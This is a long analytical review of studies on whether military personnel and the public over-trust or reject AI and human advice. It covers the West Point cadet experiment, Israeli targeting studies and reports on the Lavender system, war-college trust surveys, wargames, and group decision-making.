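0.23 × 40,255 ÷ 50,257 ≈ 18.4%.

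That is 4.6 points below 23%, so a source effect of zero would produce almost exactly the published figure.

### Does knowing more about AI reduce reliance on it?

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They predicted that complete novices would distrust AI, beginners would trust it too much, and people with a strong background would know when to check it.

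To test this, they combined respondents' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index from 0 to 1. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top.

The fall is less certain than the rise. The regression behind these predictions has the form

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289b − 1.547b²,

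where b is the score on the index. The prediction of 16% corresponds to a score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9, where the same equation gives about 19%. Three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so relatively few people determine the shape of the curve beyond that point. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

The curve also doesn't directly measure errors. A well-informed person may switch less often because they recognise bad advice or because they reject all advice. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence for the first explanation. Among people who did badly during practice, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

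Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets, with an average score of 0.41, are further along the curve towards good calibration. Whether they are depends on where the curve peaks. In the raw data, switching peaks at a score of about 0.2, but the equation's peak is at 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547) ≈ 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' average. On the original weighting of the index, the cadets would score about 0.39 and the young public about 0.25, so the equation predicts that cadets would switch slightly more often than the public, by less than one percentage point. They switched much less often, so something other than the AI-background curve must explain most of the difference.

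### How often did cadets follow bad advice?

Kahn and colleagues started with two opposing predictions. Officers might rely on AI too much because modern combat demands fast decisions, or West Point's training might teach cadets to check AI advice, since all of them study AI and military technology whatever their major. Either way, they expected cadets to reject correct advice less often than the public.

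In May 2025, the director of a compulsory international relations course invited 529 cadets to take the survey, and 236 completed it. They earned bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. The comparison group was the 702 people in Horowitz and Kahn's sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice. The shares marked "about" in the table are based on the assumption that half of the advice was wrong, as the design implies.

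| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice | About 18% | About 8% |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| As a share of rounds with correct advice | About 90% | About 89% |

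The 9.0% and 3.9% understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they include rounds in which the advice was right. A regression restricted to 870 rounds with wrong advice gives 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice accuracy, AI background and attitudes to AI. Halving the number of rounds used to calculate the original percentages gives similar figures.

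The cadets' advantage is statistically significant but imprecisely estimated, because it is based on only 20 errors. A second version of the regression estimates it at 10.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 18 points, so the true difference could be modest or very large.

Cadets may be even better at resisting wrong advice than these figures suggest. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and cadets were much more accurate than the public during practice. If they were also more accurate in the test, they had more correct answers that wrong advice could have led them to change.

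### Did both groups really reject correct advice equally often?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was about equally common in the two groups. But by their count, people rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes many rounds in which the respondent was already right and the AI agreed.

Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to match it, which is impossible for someone who already gave the same answer. The number of rounds analysed suggests that they included rounds in which the respondent and the AI already agreed. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, about 45% of them with AI advice, so there were roughly 1,580 easier rounds with advice. The analysis covers 1,592, which must be nearly all of them.

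Excluding rounds in which the advice matched the first answer could change the comparison. If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, correct advice would have contradicted them in only about 59 of 258 rounds. They switched in about 29 of those, so they would have rejected correct advice in about half of them. The same calculation for the public, whose practice accuracy was 52%, gives a rejection rate of about 80%.

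On these assumptions, cadets would be less prone to algorithm aversion, as the researchers predicted. But the estimate is sensitive to small changes. If cadets received correct advice in 248 rounds instead of 258, their rejection rate would be about two thirds. Accuracy in the test may also have differed from accuracy during practice, when respondents had unlimited time. The researchers could settle the matter by using their existing data to count the rounds in which the AI disagreed with the first answer.

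### Are cadets wary of machines or of advice?

To test whether cadets distrust machines in particular, the researchers compared how often participants switched after AI advice and after human advice across all ten rounds. The rates they published are much lower than the overall rates in their descriptive tables (23% for the public and 14% for cadets).

The likely reason is that the researchers divided the switches after each kind of advice by all the rounds with advice, rather than only the rounds with that kind. For the public, the rates of 12.1% for AI and 11.1% for humans add up to 23.2%, almost exactly the overall rate. Each adviser appeared in about half of the rounds with advice, so doubling the published rates gives the approximate chance of switching after advice from each.

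| | Public, published | Public, doubled | Cadets, published | Cadets, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 12.1% | 24.2% | 6.5% | 13.0% |
| Human analyst | 11.1% | 22.2% | 6.1% | 12.2% |
| Source effect | +1.0 point | +2.0 points | +0.4 points | +0.8 points |
| Extensively tested adviser | 11.7% | 23.4% | 8.5% | 17.0% |
| Adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 22.8% | 4.6% | 9.2% |
| Effect of testing | +0.3 points | +0.6 points | +3.9 points | +7.8 points |

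The correction is imperfect for cadets, whose two source rates add up to 12.6% instead of 14%. The comparison between advisers does not depend on the correction, because doubling both rates leaves their ratio unchanged.

Whether advice came from an AI or a human had no statistically significant effect in either group. On the doubled rates, the size of this effect differs between the groups by 1.2 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way if each round counts as independent. The groups differ much more in how often they switched, with cadets switching about 11 points less often than the public after AI advice and 10 points less often after human advice. A general reluctance among cadets to change their answers would explain both differences.

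In the task, cadets treated the AI and the human analyst almost identically, though a survey of their attitudes alone might have led researchers to expect them to trust the human more. Kahn and colleagues report attitudes as the percentage who agree with a statement minus the percentage who disagree. On whether AI is more accurate than humans, this figure was +26.6 for the public and −6.9 for cadets.

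Cadets switched only about half as often as the public, even though their average score on the overall index of trust was slightly higher (0.61, compared with 0.59). They were also more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to see many beneficial uses for it, but more likely to consider it dangerous.

### When testing makes a difference

The study's clearest difference between cadets and young members of the public was in how they responded to the description of the adviser. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser, human or machine, was described as extensively tested, while the young members of the public hardly reacted. On the doubled rates, the gap between the two effects is about 7 points, roughly twice its margin of error.

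In Horowitz and Kahn's full sample, extensive testing increased switching by just under two points. A prediction from that sample would have been right about the direction of the cadets' reaction but greatly underestimated its size. Such an underestimate could be a serious mistake for a defence ministry deciding whether to put test results on an operator's screen.

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' reaction as evidence of "justified confidence", West Point's term for trust that matches a system's real accuracy. The reaction was reasonable given how the advisers were described. But the researchers randomised separately whether the advice was right, so advisers described as extensively tested were wrong as often as those described as untested.

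Every kind of adviser was right only about half the time, so anyone who could do better than chance on their own was better off ignoring the advice. Always following it would have lowered the accuracy of a cadet from 77% to about 50%, and that of a member of the public from 52% to about 50%.

People who stick to their first answers therefore do better in the experiment. An armed force would probably not use an aid that was wrong half the time, and with one that was right 95% of the time, the same reluctance to change answers could be a serious weakness. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* made that kind of error. To learn whether cadets are well calibrated or merely stubborn, researchers would need to vary the adviser's true accuracy and let respondents discover it.

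### Skill, effort and chance

Cadets may have needed the advice less than the public did. The young members of the public scored 52% in practice, even with unlimited time and a clear view, while guessing between the two possible answers would average 50%. Many of them probably did not understand the task or did not try very hard.

Careless answers can look like automation bias. Someone who clicks at random will get the first answer right half the time, then change it half the time. This person will appear to follow bad advice, without having read it, in a quarter of the rounds where the AI is wrong. If 30% of the public clicked at random, they would account for 7.5 of the 18 percentage points in the public's error rate.

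The regression adjusts for practice accuracy, but five rounds are too few to measure a person's skill well. If everyone had guessed, practice scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.22. The young public's scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, so about three quarters of the variation in their scores was luck. Adjusting for such a noisy measure can remove only a small part of the difference in skill and effort.

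The full public sample offers a better clue. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every round wrong. Those with perfect scores switched about 20% of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16% when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to people with low scores.

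In both respects, members of the public with perfect scores behaved more like cadets. They switched after AI advice 18% of the time, roughly halfway between cadets (about 13%) and the young public (about 24%). The comparison is approximate because the perfect scorers came from all age groups. Still, it suggests that researchers could make a public sample a better guide to officers by training respondents until they can do the task, paying them for correct answers and removing inattentive ones.

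Sex explains much less of the difference in switching. In the full sample, women switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often than men. The share of women was 29 percentage points higher in the young public sample than among the cadets, which would account for only about one point of the difference between those two groups.

### Nine countries and three years

The cadets attend an American academy, while the public sample comes from nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for country in their main analysis, but not in the regression comparing cadets with the public. Part of the apparent effect of West Point may therefore be a difference between Americans and other people. Comparing cadets only with the Americans in the public sample would avoid this problem, but there are only about 78 of them if the 702 respondents are spread evenly across the nine countries.

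The public also took the survey earlier, in 2022, while the cadets took it in May 2025, after chatbots such as ChatGPT had become widely available. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still valid for three reasons. Identifying the aircraft doesn't require technological knowledge, so the task is no easier than it was in 2022. The average person may not have learned much about AI since then, especially outside the United States. And the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training.

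The first reason applies to people's initial answers but not to their use of advice. The aircraft are the same, but "an AI algorithm" may mean something different to someone who consults a chatbot every day. The second reason was debatable in 2025 and is weaker now that so many people have used such systems and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues accept that greater exposure to AI since 2022 explains some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background. Among the cadets, 14% answered both knowledge questions correctly, compared with 0.28% of the full public sample three years earlier.

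Even so, the time gap probably does not explain the cadets' general reluctance to switch. New experience with AI should mainly affect how people treat AI advice, but cadets were also about 10 points less likely to switch after advice from a human. The AI-background curve also suggests a small effect, since moving the young public from its score of 0.25 to the peak at 0.42 would raise predicted switching by less than one point. This assumes that the curve has not changed, but it may have if people now judge AI by the chatbots they use.

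The time gap is a bigger problem for the finding about automation bias. Kahn and colleagues report how often each group followed wrong advice from the AI in the easier rounds, but not how often each group followed wrong advice from the human analyst. Without the figures for the analyst, a change in attitudes to AI since 2022 could account for part of the difference. Giving the same task to a new public sample would be the simplest way to test this, and would cost far less than recruiting more officers.

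### Did West Point's training make the difference?

The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence. Kahn and colleagues did not test cadets before their training or assign some to go without it, and they say they cannot definitively prove that training caused the result.

West Point cadets differ from other students in many ways before their first class, since they chose a military career and the academy selected them. They also have a practical reason to take an aircraft-identification task seriously, because they may have to use similar systems in combat. Any of these differences could make them more careful.

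The regression offers little support for the idea that AI knowledge is what protects cadets. After adjustment for the other factors, people with a stronger AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Training could still help in ways the index does not measure, for example by teaching cadets to check their evidence before changing a decision. In that case, a course on careful judgement might help more than one on how AI works.

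Researchers could test this by teaching a random half of new cadets about automation bias before giving everyone the task. Comparing first-year cadets with those about to graduate would be quicker, but the graduating class would exclude dropouts. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The results may therefore be a better guide to what armed forces could achieve than to how most soldiers use AI today.

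### How far is a cadet from a policy elite?

Few cadets will become generals. According to Army Times' *How we confirmed a West Point football to general pipeline* (2022), 22,597 officers entered the US Army through West Point between 1975 and 1998. Of all the officers who joined by any route in those years, 953 became active-duty generals. Even if all 953 had attended West Point, they would make up about 4% of its graduates from that period. At that rate, the 236 cadets in the study would include at most about ten future generals. Across the US armed forces, generals and admirals make up just under 0.4% of officers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

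Those ten may not be typical of their class. By the time they reach senior rank, they will have seen some systems work and others fail, and they may have forgotten much of what they learned at the academy. More experience might not improve their use of advice, since professional forecasters sometimes discount useful algorithms. Senior officers' trust in AI may also depend on considerations that a cadet has never faced.

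Cadets are much closer to the people who would do the task. They become second lieutenants when they graduate, and some could work with decision aids soon afterwards. The cadets were more accurate in practice than the public, less easily misled by the AI and more responsive to information about testing. These results count against Horowitz and Kahn's original statement that there was no reason to assume that the public would differ from the people who identify aircraft in a real crisis.

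Deciding whether to launch a strike differs from recognising an aircraft because no guide shows the right answer, the decision-maker usually has advisers to consult, and both acting and waiting can have terrible consequences. Kahn and colleagues recommend similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the armed forces, and officers in the middle and later stages of their careers. For the most senior of them, the task would have to include choosing a course of action as well as recognising an aircraft.

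## What do studies of soldiers, senior officers and security experts add?

Israeli military personnel were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from a human than when it came from a machine. Senior American officers trusted an AI-enabled military technology more when a human shared control of it. Both results are evidence against the idea that military personnel automatically defer to machines. They are weaker evidence on whether public samples can stand in for military ones, because neither study included a public sample.

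### Approving strikes on a replica system

For the Israeli study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision aid used in military targeting, then tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. These details come from the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026). The replica has an advantage over a questionnaire that mentions only "an AI system", because participants don't have to imagine the system.

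The experiments compared target intelligence from AI with that from human analysts. Before they had results, the researchers thought the difference could go either way. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* explains that soldiers might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human assessments because they worry about AI's limits and about who would answer for a mistake.

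*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from humans rather than AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

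The abstract describes the extra information a little more cautiously, as reducing the aversion to AI rather than removing it. This caution is sensible because, if half of the participants took part in each experiment and each judged one strike, the margin of error for a source effect would be about six percentage points either way. A remaining five-point preference for human analysts could easily go undetected.

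The difference could also disappear in two ways. Suppose soldiers approve 70% of strikes based on human intelligence and 60% of those based on machine intelligence. Extra detail could raise the second figure to 70%, or it could make soldiers more careful and lower the first to 60%. An army that added explanations to its screens would carry out more strikes in the first case and fewer in the second.

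### Preferring a human is not the same as checking the machine

Shandler and colleagues call their result algorithmic aversion, but strictly speaking it is a source effect, which could be consistent with either automation bias or algorithm aversion.

Suppose the evidence justifies 40 of 100 proposed strikes, and soldiers approve 70 when the intelligence comes from a human and 60 when it comes from a machine. They prefer the human source, but they still approve at least 20 unjustified strikes when the intelligence comes from the machine. If the human analysts are more accurate, however, approving more of their targets is good judgement rather than aversion to machines.

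Approving a strike is harder to score as right or wrong than identifying an aircraft, because officers must weigh a military gain against civilian deaths, and two careful officers may weigh them differently.

The Israeli result also differs from the West Point one, where neither cadets nor young members of the public cared much whether advice came from an AI or a human. This may be because the stakes were different. A cadet who misidentified a drawing of an aircraft harmed nobody, even within the scenario. The Israeli participants had to decide whether to kill people in the scenario they were given, and they preferred human intelligence most strongly when more bystanders would die.

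An older study of soldiers fits this explanation. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) describes 2017 research in which Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald questioned the specialists who coordinate air strikes with American ground forces. These specialists trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings. A human flies the drone by remote control, so this preference can't be a simple distrust of algorithms. When lives depend on the result, soldiers may want someone who shares the danger or who can see more of the battlefield.

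The Israeli study does not support conclusions about elites in general, because "military personnel" is a broad category and most soldiers never approve an air strike. Israel also conscripts much of its population, so an Israeli online panel would include many people who have served. According to a reader's summary beneath Schneier's post, approval was higher among men, conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. If that is right, any gap between soldiers and the public could arise partly because the two groups contain different proportions of these people.

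### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Press reports from the war in Gaza describe officers using these systems very differently. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) relied on six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand involvement, who described Lavender, an AI program that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said that humans often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers knew that the system erred in about 10% of cases.

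At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At five minutes each, the review would take more than 3,000 hours. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking whether they were male would have caught few of them.

Whether it is automation bias to follow a system that is right nine times in ten depends on the cost of its mistakes. Let B be the value of striking a real militant and C the harm of striking someone wrongly marked. Acting on the machine's word alone is worthwhile, even in this crude calculation, only if

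0.9 × B > 0.1 × C,

which means that C must be less than nine times B. An officer who considers a wrongful killing more than nine times as bad as a missed militant should check further. The calculation also leaves out relatives and neighbours, although Abraham reports that the army usually struck these men at home, at night, with their families present.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the claim that officers handed their judgement to a machine. The Jerusalem Post published *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* in September 2026, after the film *NAZA* had made similar accusations. The newspaper reports that trained air force and legal officials take part in targeting decisions, that the air force sometimes diverted missiles already in flight when civilians appeared, and that limits on acceptable civilian deaths were never meant to make approval automatic.

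The accounts six officers gave journalists cannot show how common 20-second approvals were. An army accused of serious crimes also has reason to present its procedures favourably. But even if the officers' accounts are accurate and typical, they don't necessarily contradict the experiments.

### How both could be true

The officers described how quickly they approved the machine's targets, but there is no matching figure for targets that human analysts had found, which they may have approved just as quickly. Officers could prefer human intelligence to the machine's and still check very little of either.

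Orders are another possible explanation. Abraham reports that the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. An officer who skips a check under such a policy may not particularly trust the machine, and would be free to hesitate in an experiment.

Officers in the war also faced pressure for more targets, which survey respondents do not. In a strongly critical essay, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff said that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. That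 is about 430 a day, compared with fewer than 150 a day in 2014.

Officers who approve AI-generated targets less often can still carry out more strikes if the system produces enough targets. In work with Yuval Shany, Shereshevsky argues that the greater danger of these systems is the number of lawful targets they produce. A human-led process might identify 100 targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 80% of the human-identified targets but only 40% of the AI-generated ones, they would carry out 80 strikes in the first case and 7,300 in the second. Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical and nobody yet knows whether armies without such systems would destroy much less.

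Finally, people may behave more carefully when they know researchers are studying them, as another commenter on Schneier's post suggested. They may be especially careful about AI targeting after so much public criticism of it.

A follow-up experiment could test several of these explanations with the same replica. Researchers could randomly give some soldiers 20 seconds and others five minutes, add 50 targets to the queue, or include a commander's instruction to accept the system's list. If soldiers still preferred human intelligence under all these conditions, the result would be much better evidence of how they would act in war.

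### What makes senior officers trust an AI-enabled technology

American war-college students are closer to high office than most of the Israeli participants probably were, since the US military draws its generals and admirals from officers like them. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army War College and the US Naval War College, most of them aged 36 to 55. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) gives the full results.

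Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a scenario at once. Each officer imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary. A computer then filled in nine features at random:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- its degree of autonomy
- the number of civilians killed
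- the number of friendly soldiers saved
- its contribution to the mission
- who regulates it
- which other country has adopted it

Each officer rated their trust from 1 to 5 for nine random combinations. Lushenko reports nearly 100 high-quality responses and more than 800 ratings.

Because the features vary independently, a researcher can average the ratings of all fully autonomous systems, for example, regardless of their other features. This average is called a marginal mean. The average marginal component effect is the change in trust when one feature switches from its baseline to another value, averaged over all the other features. Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 is the neutral midpoint.

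| Feature | Average trust (0 to 1) | On the original scale (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| Control shared with a human | 0.68 | 3.7 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 | 3.8 |
| US regulation | 0.66 | 3.6 |
| International regulation | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 | 2.9 |

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which fell by 0.31 (about one and a quarter steps on the original scale) between the lowest level of deaths (0 to 2) and the highest. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with shared control. Officers particularly disliked full autonomy in systems that carry out strikes.

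However, the officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human control did not always mean more trust. They seem to have wanted a machine that does some of the work under supervision, roughly as a decision aid does.

The officers' trust in AI was conditional rather than low, although Lushenko presents them as sceptical. Their average trust was above the midpoint even for fully autonomous systems, and fell slightly below it only for the systems that killed the most civilians.

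Lushenko emphasizes that international regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. But US regulation raised it almost as much, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The results are therefore stronger evidence that respondents prefer some regulation to none than that they prefer international regulation.

Lushenko treats p-values below 0.10 as significant, which is lenient for a study with at least 20 comparisons, since about two would meet that threshold by chance if no feature mattered. The effects of civilian deaths, precision, autonomy and regulation have p-values well below 0.10. The higher trust in systems meant for protection, and among officers who favour congressional approval of military AI, is significant only at the lenient threshold.

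### Would these officers accept advice in a crisis?

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions and crisis escalation, but the scenario describes a technology that an army uses in a war already under way. No AI system advises the officer, and no one has to decide whether to start or escalate a conflict. In the 2024 account of the same survey, Lushenko described the subject as trust in machines on the battlefield, which fits the questions better.

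The argument for extending the results to strategic decisions is that senior officers link battlefield operations to strategy, so they probably judge AI by similar standards at both levels. That may be true of some features, since an officer who wants a precise drone presumably wants an accurate warning system too. But Lushenko accepts that other scholars may disagree and suggests they add explicitly strategic scenarios to the survey.

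The scenario also told the officers how many civilians had died, how many soldiers the technology had saved and how much it had helped the mission. A low rating for a system that has killed many civilians is therefore partly a judgment of the outcome. A president deciding whether to believe a missile warning has to judge the advice before anyone knows the outcome.

Stated trust can also differ from behaviour, as it did among Skitka's students. An officer who rates a supervised system at 4 out of 5 could still override it at the first alarm, or accept everything it recommends. To find out, researchers would have to give war-college officers a series of recommendations, some of them wrong, and record how they respond. The survey suggests that the system's precision and the expected civilian deaths are the first things to vary in that experiment.

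### Cadets and their future commanders

In November 2023, a month after the officers' survey, Lushenko extended the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The cadets gave more than 4,000 ratings. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024) notes that scholars often assume such young people will trust AI in future wars.

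The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did, which is a level gap. There also seems to be an effect gap, because cadets were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. Lushenko does not attribute this willingness to misplaced optimism, but it could still be dangerous in a crisis, where a system may look vital to the mission and yet raise a false alarm.

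This comparison suggests that cadets may be a poor proxy for their commanders. The two groups belong to the same armed forces and took essentially the same survey within weeks of each other, so neither the questions nor a change in the technology can easily explain the difference. Age might explain it, but the officers had decades of service and had also grown up before smartphones, so the survey cannot separate experience from generation. Today's cadets will grow more cautious if the cause is experience, but will still be more trusting when they become generals if it is generation.

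These cadets may also differ from those at West Point, who were less easily misled by a machine than young members of the public. The two findings are compatible because one is about stated trust and the other is about correct answers. A cadet may trust AI in general and still check its answer about an aircraft's wings.

### Do the same features matter to the public?

Lushenko summarises several findings from studies that asked ordinary Americans similar questions. In a 2023 study by Sarah Kreps and colleagues, including Lushenko, the public supported AI more when it was more accurate and when machines had less control. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found in the same year that the risk of error had the largest influence on Americans' attitudes to fully autonomous weapons, and that hitting the wrong target reduced approval the most.

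| Feature | War-college officers | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Higher precision or fewer errors | More trust | More support |
| Human control | More trust when shared with the machine | More support |
| Regulation | More trust | No effect in Kreps and colleagues' study |

Precision and human control therefore seem to matter to both the public and officers, as results from the public alone would have predicted. Regulation had an effect only among officers, so a study of the public would have missed it.

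Officers plausibly have more reason than ordinary citizens to care about regulation, because a commander, unlike a citizen, could face investigation or lose a career over a machine's mistake. Clear rules make it easier to show that the decision to use the machine was proper. Lushenko suggests that international rules may help to spread responsibility for civilian deaths.

But this comparison is indirect and much weaker than a paired experiment. The officers rated their trust, while most of the public studies measured support or approval. People can support a weapon they don't expect to work perfectly, or oppose using one they trust to work. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on a representative American sample that separately measured support for using force, trust in the system, and how much people blamed drone operators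 when a mistake killed civilians.

The studies also differ in their scenarios and in what counts as high precision or strict regulation. The size of an effect depends on the two conditions being compared. Moving from no rules to an international treaty is a bigger change than moving from one national rule to another, and could have a bigger effect on members of the public and elites alike.

Even with identical questions, a sample of about 100 officers would be barely large enough to show that officers and the public react differently to regulation. The standard error of the regulation effect among the officers was about 0.03. With a huge public sample for comparison, the smallest difference researchers could reliably detect would be about 2.8 × 0.03 ≈ 0.08, almost as large as the officers' whole reaction to regulation. They would need about 400 officers to detect a difference half that size.

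The study would still be cheap. The survey already exists, the public would be easy to recruit, and the effect of civilian deaths is so large that a sample of even 100 officers could be enough to show whether the public reacts only two thirds as strongly as officers do.

### When a team has to decide

Presidents and generals rarely decide alone, but a survey records what one person thinks before anyone has objected. In a wargame, the players have to debate and agree on a decision. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared security experts with language models in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China.

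The game includes an AI-guided decision system, and the researchers varied its accuracy. Some players learned that extensive testing had found it correct in 70–85% of its threat assessments, others in 95–99%. The researchers also varied the crew's preparation. In one version, the crew had basic computer-based training and only some members had hands-on practice. In the other, the crew was well trained, and the system had been tested in stressful conditions much like those of the crisis.

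Players then discussed how to use the system. They could order the crew to hold fire unless the president approved. They could also let the AI choose the target and decide when to fire, let it choose only the target, or leave both decisions to humans.

These options separate choosing targets from deciding to fire, which most surveys combine. A team that lets the AI pick targets but keeps the decision to fire is using it as a decision aid, while a team that delegates both has automated the attack. The accuracy treatment is also more informative than the one at West Point, where "extensively tested" advisers were wrong about half the time. Experts should delegate more to a system that makes three mistakes in 100 than to one that makes 25. If they delegated equally to both, they would be trusting the worse system too much or the better one too little.

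Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer studied automation in a nuclear crisis game with 580 players. They varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that worked against its rival's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was vulnerable to such an attack. They let players choose whether to use automation instead of assigning it. Vulnerability did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons, but it encouraged them to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it.

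That resembles the reasoning behind the Soviet Dead Hand. It also suggests that a person's trust in AI may not reliably predict whether they will automate a decision. A leader who dislikes machines may still automate if the alternative is losing the ability to retaliate.

Games of this kind need many participants because a team that makes one joint decision counts as one observation. A study of 100 experts working alone, split between two conditions, could reliably detect an effect as small as about 0.56 SD. If the same experts worked in teams of five, they would make only 20 decisions, and the effect would have to be about 1.25 SD to be detected as reliably.

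### Do groups correct their members' mistakes?

A group might protect a leader from bad advice if its members make different mistakes. In the undergraduate thesis on North Korea, 31.4% of the people with a previously reliable AI followed its recommendation to strike. Suppose that five such people decide independently and then vote. The chance that at least three of them favour a strike is

10 × 0.314³ × 0.686² + 5 × 0.314⁴ × 0.686 + 0.314⁵ ≈ 18%.

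The vote removes over 40% of the mistaken strikes. But if each person had a 60% chance of following the AI, a majority would do so 68% of the time, and the vote would increase the number of mistaken strikes.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. All five people would see the same AI recommendation, so whatever makes it persuasive to one is likely to persuade the others. They would also talk before voting, and a confident general could persuade the rest.

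Joshua Kertzer and three colleagues ran three large experiments to test whether groups reduce biases in foreign policy decisions. They studied well-known biases that tend to make people more hawkish, such as taking bigger risks to avoid a loss and dismissing a proposal because an adversary made it. Groups were just as prone to these biases as individuals. Groups with a leader did not differ significantly from those that decided as equals, and diverse groups did about as well as similar-minded ones.

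None of those biases concerns a machine's advice, so the result carries over only if automation bias works the same way. There is some reason to think it does, because if team members all tend to save effort by trusting the machine, discussion would not cancel out that tendency. But a team, unlike an individual, can divide the work. One member could examine the raw indicators without seeing the AI's conclusion, then report to the others before they see that conclusion. Researchers could randomly assign some teams to work this way and compare how often these and other teams follow a false alarm.

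## Does expertise reduce reliance on machine advice or increase it?

Experts usually follow a machine's wrong advice less often than novices do, but some also reject more of its correct advice. Much depends on what they are expert in. A general who has studied Russia for 30 years may not know how to read a radar screen or how AI systems fail, even though people under their command know both.

### Four kinds of expertise

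| Kind of expertise | Why it might weaken deference | Why it might strengthen deference |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Confidence in one's own judgement | Awareness of how hard the subject is to predict |
| Skill at the task | Ability to check the advice | Long use of a system that is nearly always right |
| Knowledge of AI | Familiarity with the ways such systems fail | Familiarity with how often they outperform people |
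| Rank and accountability | A personal reason to check before deciding | Cover against blame for anyone who follows procedure |

Confidence and the ability to check advice both make people less deferential, but they affect accuracy differently. A radar operator who can check a track will mostly reject bad advice, while someone who is only confident may reject good and bad advice alike. People are attached to their own judgement. In one experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 88% of participants preferred to stake a bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another person's, but only 66% preferred it to their own.

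*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a machine as its output becomes harder to verify. Expertise is of little use without time to apply it, so an officer with ten seconds to judge a missile warning may defer to the machine as much as a novice would.

Experience with a reliable system can also make people careless. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) quote an email from Jon McNeill, who was then Tesla's president and probably knew more about the company's Autopilot than almost any other driver. He had tested it and missed motorway exits while busy with emails and calls.

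### Measuring how far people move

Logg and colleagues measured reliance as the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 30%, receives advice of 60% and settles on 40%. The weight is

(40 − 30) ÷ (60 − 30) = 1/3.

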